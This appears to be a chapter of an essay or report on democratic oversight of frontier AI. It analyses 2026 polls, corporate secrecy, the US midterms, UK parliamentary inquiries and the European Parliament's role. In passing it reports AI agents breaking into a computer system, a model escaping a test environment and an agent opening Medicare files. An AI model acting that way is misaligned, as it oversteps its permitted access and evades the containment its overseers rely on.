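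There is still little public debate about frontier AI, because most people care more about other issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The same voters thought the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI development. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. This gives some reason for caution about the finding on who should decide, but makes AI's low ranking more credible.

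### News audiences and chatbots

By one estimate, about 5 per cent of internet news users are in the echo chambers often blamed for weak public debate, relying online only on partisan outlets that suit their politics. *How Many People Live in Politically Partisan Online News Echo Chambers in Different Countries?* (Richard Fletcher, Craig Robertson and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, 2021) based this estimate on survey data from seven countries and found a higher share in the United States. People who used no online news at all were often a larger group.

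If that holds for AI, the main obstacle is indifference to news, and breaking up echo chambers would do little to reduce it. But the study predates ChatGPT, and it measured which outlets people used, so it cannot show whether they trusted what opponents said there, which was Habermas's main worry.

People who read the same amount about AI may still read about different things. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60 per cent were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets emphasised ethics, including discrimination. This split matters for the third condition because it affects which considerations readers learn to treat as relevant. However, the articles are from 2018, when few readers had used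 a language model and no AI agent had broken into a computer system.

Chatbots could divide audiences in a different way, because only the user sees a chatbot's answer, so others cannot publicly dispute it as they can a newspaper article. So far, most people do not get their news this way. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, 7 per cent used chatbots for news each week, rising to 15 per cent of those under 25. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in the Associated Press poll, 21 per cent of American adults used AI, or planned to, for information about a candidate or ballot issue.

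A few AI models answer most of the questions people ask chatbots, so greater use might give millions of people much the same account of an event and need not fragment the debate. In a debate about frontier AI, though, that account would come from products of the companies whose oversight was in dispute.

### Similar opinions across borders

The best comparative evidence comes from a survey of 24,493 people in the United Kingdom, eight other European countries, the United States and South Korea. Researchers at four institutions asked whether people supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from around 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in the United Kingdom, according to an article in Social Europe (2026). The article dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024 and 2025 in another, but either way the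 survey came before the incidents of 2026.

A majority in every country does not show that respondents were taking part in one debate, since Italians and South Koreans can reach the same view without hearing each other's reasons. Respondents also agreed less about where an authority should sit. They gave roughly equal support to national governance and to governance above the national level, and those who wanted the latter were split between regional bodies such as the European Union and global ones such as the United Nations.

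American voters are just as divided about working with other countries on AI regulation. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 51 per cent of registered voters favoured coordinating internationally and 49 per cent preferred to act alone. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans chose acting alone. Nearly eight in ten of the same voters called federal regulation urgent.

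Separate national debates are a problem for an oversight body with international powers even when they lead to similar opinions. Peters, Sifft and colleagues (2005) argue in *National and transnational public spheres* that confining public debate to individual nation states threatens the legitimacy of transnational institutions. If such a body halted a training run, Italians and South Koreans who had both wanted a regulator might judge the order by different standards. Each public would hear mainly from its own politicians and press about whether the body had done its job.

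### What agreement in polls leaves open

In the most widely quoted American poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of respondents supported requiring companies that develop AI systems to meet independent safety standards, “even if it slows down AI development”, and 9 per cent opposed it. The university interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

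The question usefully mentions a delay, but it doesn't say how long the delay would be or who would write the standards. Some people who answered yes may have imagined two weeks, and others ten years. When the university asked about pace, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. These two groups would disagree about whether a regulator should halt a particular training run.

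Competition with China is another trade-off that the 86 per cent figure does not capture. In the same poll, 69 per cent thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how respondents rank this against safety. A voter can sincerely hold both views and have to choose between them only when a halt is ordered.

A second poll, by the Wall Street Journal, found that 57 per cent of Americans favour immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favour pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place, according to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026). Austin does not give the sample, the dates or the exact questions, so these numbers deserve less weight than Quinnipiac's. If the second question did combine the two pauses, as her description suggests, someone who is angry about electricity bills but doesn't care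 about training runs could have said yes alongside someone afraid of human extinction.

Small changes in wording can also make the same public look frightened or calm. Quinnipiac found 73 per cent very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In early October, 62 per cent of voters told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk (Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). But in the poll for ABC News and the Washington Post that month, only 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction. People can worry about an event they think unlikely, so these answers are compatible, but the answers would support quite different thresholds for halting a training run.

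People disagree most visibly about who should decide, and here the results depend on the choices a pollster offers:

- When Fox News made 1,001 registered voters choose one overseer in December 2025, 28 per cent picked the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*).
- When Fox News let voters give several parties “a great deal” of responsibility in May 2026, 54 per cent did so for the tech industry, 51 per cent for the federal government and 39 per cent for the states.
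- When a Harris poll for Harvard offered regulation by a bipartisan government agency, 74 per cent wanted it (MediaPost's *Poll* (2026)).

The 74 per cent is more likely a sign that the word "bipartisan" appeals to voters who trust neither party than a mandate for a new regulator. In the Associated Press poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats to handle AI better and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither. Voters are also divided over the roles of the states and Congress. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that half of voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20 per cent would let states keep their own rules indefinitely. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) concludes that Americans want action but have little consensus on how to regulate AI or whom to trust to do it.

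Even a perfectly worded poll differs from a debate, because respondents answer alone, without giving reasons or learning why others disagree. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) partly addressed this in a survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, which had respondents consider the argument that regulation may harm innovation. They were receptive to it, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI that were before Congress. Respondents still could not reply or raise objections that the researchers had not thought of.

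Austin treats the 86 per cent as the will of the people, which she says a handful of officials have replaced with their own preferences. The figure supports part of her complaint, because a government that rejects all binding standards is at odds with most of its citizens and cannot plausibly blame a noisy minority. But the figure doesn't show which standards those citizens would accept after hearing arguments about the drawbacks of each. On the Habermasian view, the will of the people gets its authority from that kind of argument, which has yet to happen when a poll is taken.

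### Secrecy inside companies and governments

Even people who read the same newspapers and trusted one another could not debate facts that only the developer knows. To judge a halt order, they would need some idea of what the model did in testing, how well its safeguards worked and what would be lost by delaying. The developer holds most of this information. Secrecy is therefore a separate obstacle from fragmentation, and better journalism or better-informed voters would only partly overcome it.

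openDemocracy's *Frontier Politics*, an opinion essay, complains that the workings of frontier developers are largely a mystery and that contracts bind former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to silence. The silence is not complete, since the essay itself relies on a published account of working at OpenAI by Calvin French-Owen. When he arrived and asked about the research plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though OpenAI has since adopted one. Part of what the public would like to know may therefore not exist in any settled form, even inside the company.

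There are good reasons for some secrecy. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that probably only dozens of people at a developer truly “need to know” the key details of an algorithmic breakthrough, and that companies could vet and monitor them closely. To decide how much risk to accept, the public needs test results, incident reports and an account of the safeguards, but not those details. Some of the information the public needs may also be risky to publish, because a full description of how a safeguard failed could help someone defeat it again. Still, the reasons for keeping an algorithm secret do not justify concealing that a model escaped a test environment.

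Governments also keep some of their work on AI secret. Austin describes how the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, investigated AI companies for weeks without telling the public. Its chairman announced the inquiry the morning after he attended the signing of the White House accord with several of the companies under investigation. Austin objects that officials and executives are deciding how to govern AI in private meetings. The developers' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is to coordinate incident reporting, but that will help public debate only if the reports are shared outside the industry.

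The timing of public debate about frontier AI depends on what insiders choose to reveal. Americans could argue about the Hugging Face attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. A regulator could not count on public debate about an incident that a company kept secret, and companies have the most reason to stay quiet about the most serious incidents.

### The alarms of September 2026

The strongest evidence for a shared public debate comes from a few weeks in September 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI systems could escape meaningful human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower frontier AI development, outside evaluators inside the companies, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported stronger safeguards. President Trump rejected new restrictions because he thought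 they would benefit China, while Chinese officials described Amodei's proposal as an American attempt to contain their country, according to Social Europe.

For once, leaders in two countries were responding to the same proposal at the same time, which meets the first two of Eder and Kantner's conditions. The third is doubtful, because Amodei presented the matter as a safety issue, while officials in both governments judged his proposal largely by its effect on the other country's power. The further condition of mutual recognition was even further from being met, since each government treated the other mainly as a rival rather than a partner in solving a common problem.

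Americans noticed the argument, but there is little sign that it changed many minds. When CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it. An earlier Gallup survey found that Americans preferred to keep rules for safety and security even if development slowed. In October, 62 per cent told Reuters that AI could put humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Quinnipiac likewise found little change since March in the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

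Survey totals can stay stable during a lively debate. People may have kept their opinions but understood the other side better, or opposite changes may have cancelled out. Only repeated interviews with the same people could distinguish these possibilities from inattention. Opinions on AI can move within a few months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas had risen 12 points since a survey in February and March, to 61 per cent, while broader views of AI stayed the same.

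One plausible reason for the difference is that people arguing about a data centre are debating a specific decision that an authority can make. New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres, and protesters were active in dozens of states. After the September alarms, the public had no comparable decision to debate. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Congress was away until after the November elections, so nobody asked voters or their representatives to decide how dangerous a training run must be before someone may stop it.

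The United States has at least a partial common debate on frontier AI, since people of both parties argue about control and jobs in overlapping terms. The countries affected by frontier AI, taken together, come much closer to having none. There is no good evidence in either case that the public has debated the choices an oversight body has to make, such as how much risk justifies a halt and who should bear the consequences of a mistaken one.

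## National elections and parliaments as overseers

In representative democracies, voters delegate decisions such as how much risk justifies halting a training run. They elect legislators, who pass a statute that empowers a regulator. Political scientists call this a chain of delegation, because at each link people hand a decision to someone with more time or knowledge. The last link is the developer, which must obey the regulator, and accountability should run back from the developer to the voters.

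Voters elect a parliament, which passes the laws that a regulator applies. This arrangement suits a public that has not debated frontier AI in detail, since each voter has to make only a broad choice. But part of what voters wanted can be lost at each step. For example, if parliament passes a weak law, oversight will be weak even if the regulator applies the law faithfully.

### What each link can lose

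A voter has one vote for a candidate's whole programme, so a candidate can win with an AI policy that most voters dislike. Money can also narrow the choice before anyone votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. The network announced about $100 million in funding in August 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates from both major American parties. If the industry favours both candidates in a race, a voter who wants strict oversight gains little by choosing between them.

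Legislators may fail to pass a law they promised. Labour won the 2024 British general election with a manifesto commitment on the safe development of frontier models. In October 2025, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation on the promised bill was rumoured to have slipped into the following year (UK Parliament). The witness added that the government meant the bill to cover “tomorrow's models, not today's”. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's judgement that the government's approach was “increasingly out of step with public attitudes” (Parallel Parliament, 2026). People who had voted Labour partly for its AI promise could not take back that part of their vote.

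Legislators cannot foresee every model, so even a good statute uses general terms such as "unacceptable risk" and leaves unelected officials to decide what they mean in a particular case. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it. Each can leave a difficult case to the others. Regulators also need staff and money, and they told MPs and peers in February 2026 that statutory powers alone would not be enough to deal with AI's harms.

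Finally, the regulator has to get the developer to obey. The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models only when companies cooperate. No British regulator can test a model before release or block its release, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute could not get access to some developers' models for testing before release, although companies had agreed to give it at a summit in November 2023. The committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused.

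Accountability is limited because neither the regulator nor parliament can examine an incident that a developer keeps secret.

### Ostrogorski's paradox

Elections can misrepresent voters' views on AI even if every voter is well informed and every politician keeps every promise. Suppose parties X and Y disagree about taxes, health care and AI oversight. Five people each vote for the party they agree with on most of these issues. The table shows which party's position each voter prefers on each issue.

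| Voter | Taxes | Health care | AI oversight | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | X | X | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | X | X | Y | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Result | Y wins 3–2 | Y wins 3–2 | Y wins 3–2 | X wins 3–2 |

X wins the election, yet on each issue three of the five voters prefer Y's position. If Y wants a regulator that can halt training runs and X does not, X can claim a mandate to leave developers alone even though most voters want the regulator. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described this result in 1976 and named it after Moisey Ostrogorski, an early critic of permanent political parties. Ostrogorski wanted citizens to form a separate, temporary association for each issue.

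This version of the paradox cannot occur if Y's average support across the three issues is two-thirds or more. Anyone who votes for X agrees with Y on at most one of the three issues. If X wins, more than half of the voters voted for X, and the rest can at most agree with Y on everything. Y's average support must therefore be below ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 1, or two-thirds.

Polls find more support than that for independent safety standards, but the limit applies only if voters give every issue the same weight. If everyone votes on taxes alone, a party can win with an AI policy that 86 per cent of voters oppose. An election's effect on AI oversight therefore depends on how much weight voters gave the issue and whether the parties' policies on it differed.

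### The US elections of November 2026

The Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). According to Rob Wiblin, they won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that wants AI development to slow down.

Pollsters and commentators disagree about how much AI contributed:

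- In an NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.
- CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.
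- Wiblin considers AI perhaps the fourth or fifth most important driver of the backlash against the Republicans.
- Brent Buchanan, the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last in his firm's results, at 1 per cent of what drove people's votes.

Much of the gap comes from how the questions were asked, since voters who rate issues separately can call five of them major, but voters asked for the main reason for their choice can name only one. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked above data centres among voters' concerns. The two exit polls may not be independent evidence, because American networks have usually shared one survey. Most likely, hostility to data centres contributed to a victory that was mainly due to other issues.

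The NBC total of 56 per cent is weak evidence that voters support overseeing frontier AI developers, because accounts differ on what their answers were about. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites the figure as the share moved by “AI and data centers”, while Nazzaro and Frazin describe the same answers as being about data centres.

Republican voters are a real case of the bundling in Ostrogorski's example. Most told exit pollsters that they opposed a new data centre in their area, but most still voted for Republican candidates because other issues, or loyalty to the party, mattered more to them. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* presents a survey of 1,000 adults from August, in which opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 per cent to 25.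 The link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey cannot show whether data centres changed people's votes or whether Democratic supporters adopted their candidates' position.

In many races, the candidates differed little on this issue. An analysis carried by MPR News (2026) of more than $45 million in campaign advertising that mentioned data centres found that both parties mostly argued that the centres received too many tax breaks and raised electricity bills. When rival candidates agree, the result reveals little about voters' views on the issue, but voters may get what they want whoever wins. Ostrogorski's example leaves out this possibility because its parties never change their positions. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes candidates of both parties backing away from projects that their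 own leaders had courted for years. The industry's money did not prevent this, and Chow reports that groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

The parties did differ in some contests. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions on advertisements that called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and he won the seat. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the centre of AI development, but under public pressure he announced that it would issue no new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin note that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state still issuing some permits after the announcement, and officials then shut down the automatic system responsible. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium.

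Local ballot measures allowed voters to decide about data centres without also choosing a party. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 such contests. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review data centres and other developments. Hickok and Rotenberg count 46 wins in 47 contests. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in places that passed restrictions, so the separate votes revealed agreement that the party contest had partly hidden.

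A local measure can stop a building, but the developer can train its model elsewhere. The voters also did not choose a policy to replace what they rejected. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned against treating these results as a national mandate, since some places want the investment. Asked in a Newsweek discussion how policymakers could respond to workers' fears of AI, he said he did not think there was a robust set of answers yet.

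The new Congress will also find it hard to pass a strong law. American voters elect the president separately, and President Trump, who opposes binding rules on AI, can veto a bill. Under Wiblin's seat totals, the Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a bill by prolonging debate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican members of the House. Wiblin suggests that Congress could instead attach AI measures to spending and defence bills that a president can hardly refuse, question nominees for senior posts, and make company staff testify under oath. These methods give legislators some influence, but he doubts that they would be enough to slow AI development.

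### Two committee inquiries in the United Kingdom

Between elections, parliamentary committees can study a question that voters barely considered. Two British committees did this with AI in 2026, and their experience shows what scrutiny can achieve without the government's agreement.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has six members from the House of Commons and six from the unelected House of Lords. It began its inquiry in July 2025, received over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, companies, regulators and the minister for AI. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, describes the existing law as patchy and confused. The committee found that powerful developers could pass liability to the organisations that use their models, even when those organisations were less able to prevent harm. It called for an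 AI bill, a new regulator, strong sanctions and a ban on the most dangerous uses. According to ITPro, the committee also wanted a public consultation on exactly what to ban.

The inquiry's breadth made it slow. It took 14 months, and the committee acknowledged that many important developments had occurred since it finished taking evidence. The country had also changed prime minister without a general election. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, accused ministers of lacking urgency and warned that with a wait-and-see approach they would notice growing risks too late, as TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reported in Turkey.

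The committee could require the government to respond within two months, but could not require it to legislate. According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the reply did not commit the government to a bill, an oversight body with statutory powers, or a legal basis for the AI Security Institute. Ministers said they would keep the existing framework under review.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons moved much faster. It held a hearing with three panels on 13 October, which it describes in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Officials from the AI Security Institute and the government appeared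 last.

The order of the panels made it harder for anyone's account to go unanswered. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the former employees described commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial reasons for staff to stay quiet. The developers said they would not release unsafe models, but the hearings showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said senior officials had admitted the government still did not know how or when it would act.

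Five weeks after the hearing, the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British safeguards:

1. No definition of unacceptable harms or of the level of risk that is too high.
2. No statutory power to get access to models.
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims.
4. Weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company.
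5. No requirement to provide evidence of safety before release.
6. No mandatory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as models that anyone can download.
9. Inadequate liability and redress for people who suffer harm.
10. Weak protection for whistleblowers.

Most of these gaps lie between the regulator and the developer, where the UK depends on voluntary cooperation. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. That regulator could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks its developer could not control. Such a law would have limited effect because, as the committee notes, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British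 jurisdiction.

Unlike the other gaps, the first is one that technical work alone cannot fill. The committee says the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. Companies, the public and Parliament would be entitled to know who set each limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it.

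This would give the halt order in the running example a clear line of authorisation and give voters a named minister to blame. It would also concentrate much power in a government that, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights observed, has focused on the growth AI might bring. A minister who wanted a developer's investment would have a reason to tolerate more risk. MPs could reduce this danger by insisting on a vote before any limit took effect, which would also create a public record of who supported the limit.

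Under the usual timetable, ministers have until mid-January 2027 to answer the Business Committee. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave some indication of his thinking on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* quotes him as saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement through the UK's 2027 G20 presidency. He asked companies to be open about risks and offered them independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute, so their cooperation would remain voluntary for now.

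Burnham also read MPs parts of a letter from the institute. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports the institute's conclusion that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute remained highly uncertain. The public thus learned of official advice only days after the prime minister received it. By the end of November, parliamentary scrutiny had made information and commitments public, but it had not given anyone the power to stop a model.

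### Closed forums and public hearings

The US Senate took a more private approach in 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine AI Insight Forums at which technology executives and others briefed senators. The public and the press could not attend, and the Senate released no comprehensive record. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had written to Schumer that June to ask for open meetings. They complain that the resulting report emphasised new funding, barely covered safeguards and mentioned data centres once.

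Bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk systems and personal data later failed despite support in both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the closed meetings contributed to the failure, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well enough to push for them. Their explanation is hard to establish, because Congress also held public hearings on AI in 2023, including one at which Hickok testified, and those did not lead to a comprehensive law either.

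In closed meetings, senators can ask basic questions without public embarrassment, and companies can discuss security weaknesses without publicizing them. But voters cannot find out which senators accepted which claims, or whether the final report reflected what the senators heard. Legislators could hold a short private session for dangerous details and question developers about everything else in public. Hickok and Rotenberg want the next majority leader to begin with public hearings and to include workers, teachers, parents and people harmed by AI systems.

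In October 2026, Australian legislators held a hearing with OpenAI about an incident in which its agent had opened Medicare files. The next month, the government announced planned safety duties for frontier developers. This is weak evidence of parliamentary influence, because the incident might have prompted the duties without a hearing. But the hearing gave legislators a chance to question a developer before the government announced its plans.

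### Whether legislators know enough

Many television viewers have seen legislators struggle to understand technology. Prospect (2026) recalls Senator Orrin Hatch asking Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook could make money from a free product. Zuckerberg replied that it ran advertisements. That year a congressman questioned Google's chief executive about an iPhone, which Apple makes. The article also gives two more consequential examples: few British MPs understood the financial derivatives behind the 2008 crash, and most lawmakers in Britain and the United States had little grasp of the bulk surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.

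Prospect's estimate that six current legislators across both countries could question an AI developer on equal terms comes from ChatGPT and Claude, so it deserves little weight. The underlying worry is still reasonable, because legislators who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may believe whatever a developer tells them or attack the developer for show, and they may copy a lobbyist's definitions into a statute.

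The political theorist Robert Dahl considered a similar problem in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Nuclear strategy was too complicated for most citizens to master, and a mistake could be catastrophic. Dahl asked whether a small group of better-qualified people should decide instead, an arrangement he called guardianship. He rejected it because experts are not necessarily good at moral and political judgements, and nobody can assume that they will be benevolent or disinterested. This is a strong argument against letting AI engineers decide how much risk is acceptable. It does not show that legislators will judge the risk well, and Dahl admitted that it was unclear how citizens could gain control over nuclear decisions they had never controlled.

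Legislators can draw on other people's expertise. The House of Commons Library published a briefing by Rough (2026), *AI safety*, the day before the October hearing, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights had a law professor, Karen Yeung, as its special adviser. The Business Committee could also compare the accounts of former employees, companies and officials. An MP can notice that developers use different safety thresholds without understanding how a model learns.

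Outside expertise is less reliable when most of it comes from the industry. In 2008, almost everyone who understood derivatives worked for the firms that were losing control of them. The AI Security Institute has its own specialists, but it still needs the developers' permission to examine their models. Prospect also quotes Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not understand how their own AI creations work. His admission weakens the case for leaving decisions to insiders, but it also means that even the most skilful questioner may not get answers to some of the most important questions.

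Another reply is that hearings can help create the public debate that frontier AI lacks. A hearing directs attention to one issue at one time and makes identifiable people defend their claims. Legislators can ask for facts that the public needs but does not have. Wiblin would ask developers which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety tests.

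The journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in the 1920s that modern government was too complex for the public to follow, would have expected little from legislative hearings. John Dewey had more faith that the press could inform citizens. The hearings so far do not settle their disagreement, because nobody has shown that they left the wider public better informed or changed what people consider relevant. Viewers cannot question the witnesses, and a senator's blunder may reach more of them than an exchange about safety thresholds. A parliament also has limited power over executives abroad. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, refused to appear before a House of Commons committee in 2018.

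As with data centres, hearings would probably produce more debate if they concerned a specific decision, such as a coming vote on a bill. The British committees collected evidence without a government bill to examine, so newspapers, unions and campaigners had no clause to attack or defend. A bill that stated when a regulator may halt a training run would give them one, and voters could check how their representative had voted on it.

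## Elected bodies that span many publics

A law that let a British regulator halt training runs would get its democratic authority from voters in Britain. If the regulator halted a model that hospitals in Ghana were waiting for, or allowed one that later damaged Ghanaian banks, the people affected in Ghana would have had no part in electing the parliament that passed the law. This is an example of what theorists call the boundary problem, the question of who should have a say in a decision.

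One response is to let people in many countries vote together. The European Union has elected a common parliament since 1979. Facebook and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, tried worldwide votes and gave them up.

### Who should have a vote

A vote cannot settle who belongs in the electorate, because that vote would need an electorate too. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, the political theorist David Miller argues that any solution must address three questions together: where a decision applies, who may take part in it, and which issues are open to decision. Most other theorists have concentrated on who may take part, and they favour one of two principles.

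The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, and to nobody else. For an AI overseer, this means an electorate close to the whole world. The electorate is hard to narrow because who is affected depends on what the overseer decides. Halting training affects the people who would have used the model, while letting it continue may affect people whom the model later harms. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle must therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect.

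The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people subject to a decision. The philosopher Laura Valentini explains in *Who Should Decide?* (2024) that this can mean people whom an authority threatens with sanctions or people to whom it addresses commands. In either case, who gets a say over AI depends on which decision one considers. A halt order commands a single developer, so a narrow reading would let frontier AI developers elect their own overseer. But the statute behind the order forbids anyone in the country to train a dangerous model, which makes every resident a subject. If the statute also claims to apply abroad, the electorate includes the rest of the world.

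Valentini thinks no single principle can determine who should vote. In 2016 she was an Italian living in the United Kingdom, and she could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the American presidential election. She thought the American result would affect her more, yet her exclusion from the referendum seemed the greater wrong. Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, whereas it would have been impractical for the United States to include the whole world. European residents had also moved to Britain on terms that the referendum might change without giving them a say.

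On her view, a national AI regulator could be legitimate without foreign voters if there were no workable way to include them. She also thinks affected interests usually matter more to how decision makers should decide than to who should decide, so a British regulator would still have to consider patients in Ghana. But those patients could not punish a regulator that ignored them. Miller's point about issues suggests that limiting what the regulator may decide would be a partial remedy. A body that only blocks models likely to cause disasters abroad would need less from foreign voters than one that also controlled what chatbots may say to them.

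### The European Parliament

The European Parliament is the only directly elected assembly with substantial power to make law for many countries. Its 720 members come from 27 countries, which have between six and 96 seats each, and small countries have more seats per person than large ones. Voters choose among national parties, whose members then sit in cross-border groups.

Turnout in European Parliament elections fell every time from 62 per cent in 1979 to just under 43 per cent in 2014, then rose to about 51 per cent in 2019 and stayed there in 2024. It also varies widely between countries. In 2024 it was about 21 per cent in Croatia and almost 90 per cent in Belgium, where voting is compulsory.

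The political scientists Karlheinz Reif and Hermann Schmitt described the first European Parliament election as nine "second-order" national elections. Voters thought less was at stake than in choosing a national government, so fewer took part, and many used their vote to punish the party in power at home or to support a small party. Simon Hix and Michael Marsh found much the same pattern in a 2007 study of all the European elections up to 2004. Positions on Europe had a small effect on the results.

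The circumstances of the June 2024 European election weaken any claim that voters authorised a particular policy on AI. The election came three months after the Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46. In the Parliament's post-election survey, voters most often gave the cost of living and the economy as their reasons for voting. A voter who disliked the Act would also have struggled to find out how a national party's MEPs had voted on it.

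Even so, the Parliament changed the rules for frontier AI developers. The European Commission, the Union's executive, had proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, with no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Parliament's position of June 2023 added such duties. That November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models. The final compromise kept binding rules, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. The members could hold out with little help from a shared European debate on AI, because the Act needed their consent and they had committees and staff who had worked on it for two years.

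The Parliament has less influence over enforcement because the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models and make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though the Act does not mention an order to halt a training run. Members of the Parliament can question the responsible commissioner and have set up a working group to monitor how the Act is applied. They cannot dismiss the head of the AI Office. They can remove the entire Commission with a two-thirds majority, but that step is too drastic to be of much use in a dispute over one model.

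The Act also creates a boundary problem. American and Chinese companies must obey it if they offer their models in Europe, but their engineers and most of their users cannot vote there. A common parliament gives more people a vote than 27 separate ones would, but most of the world still has none.

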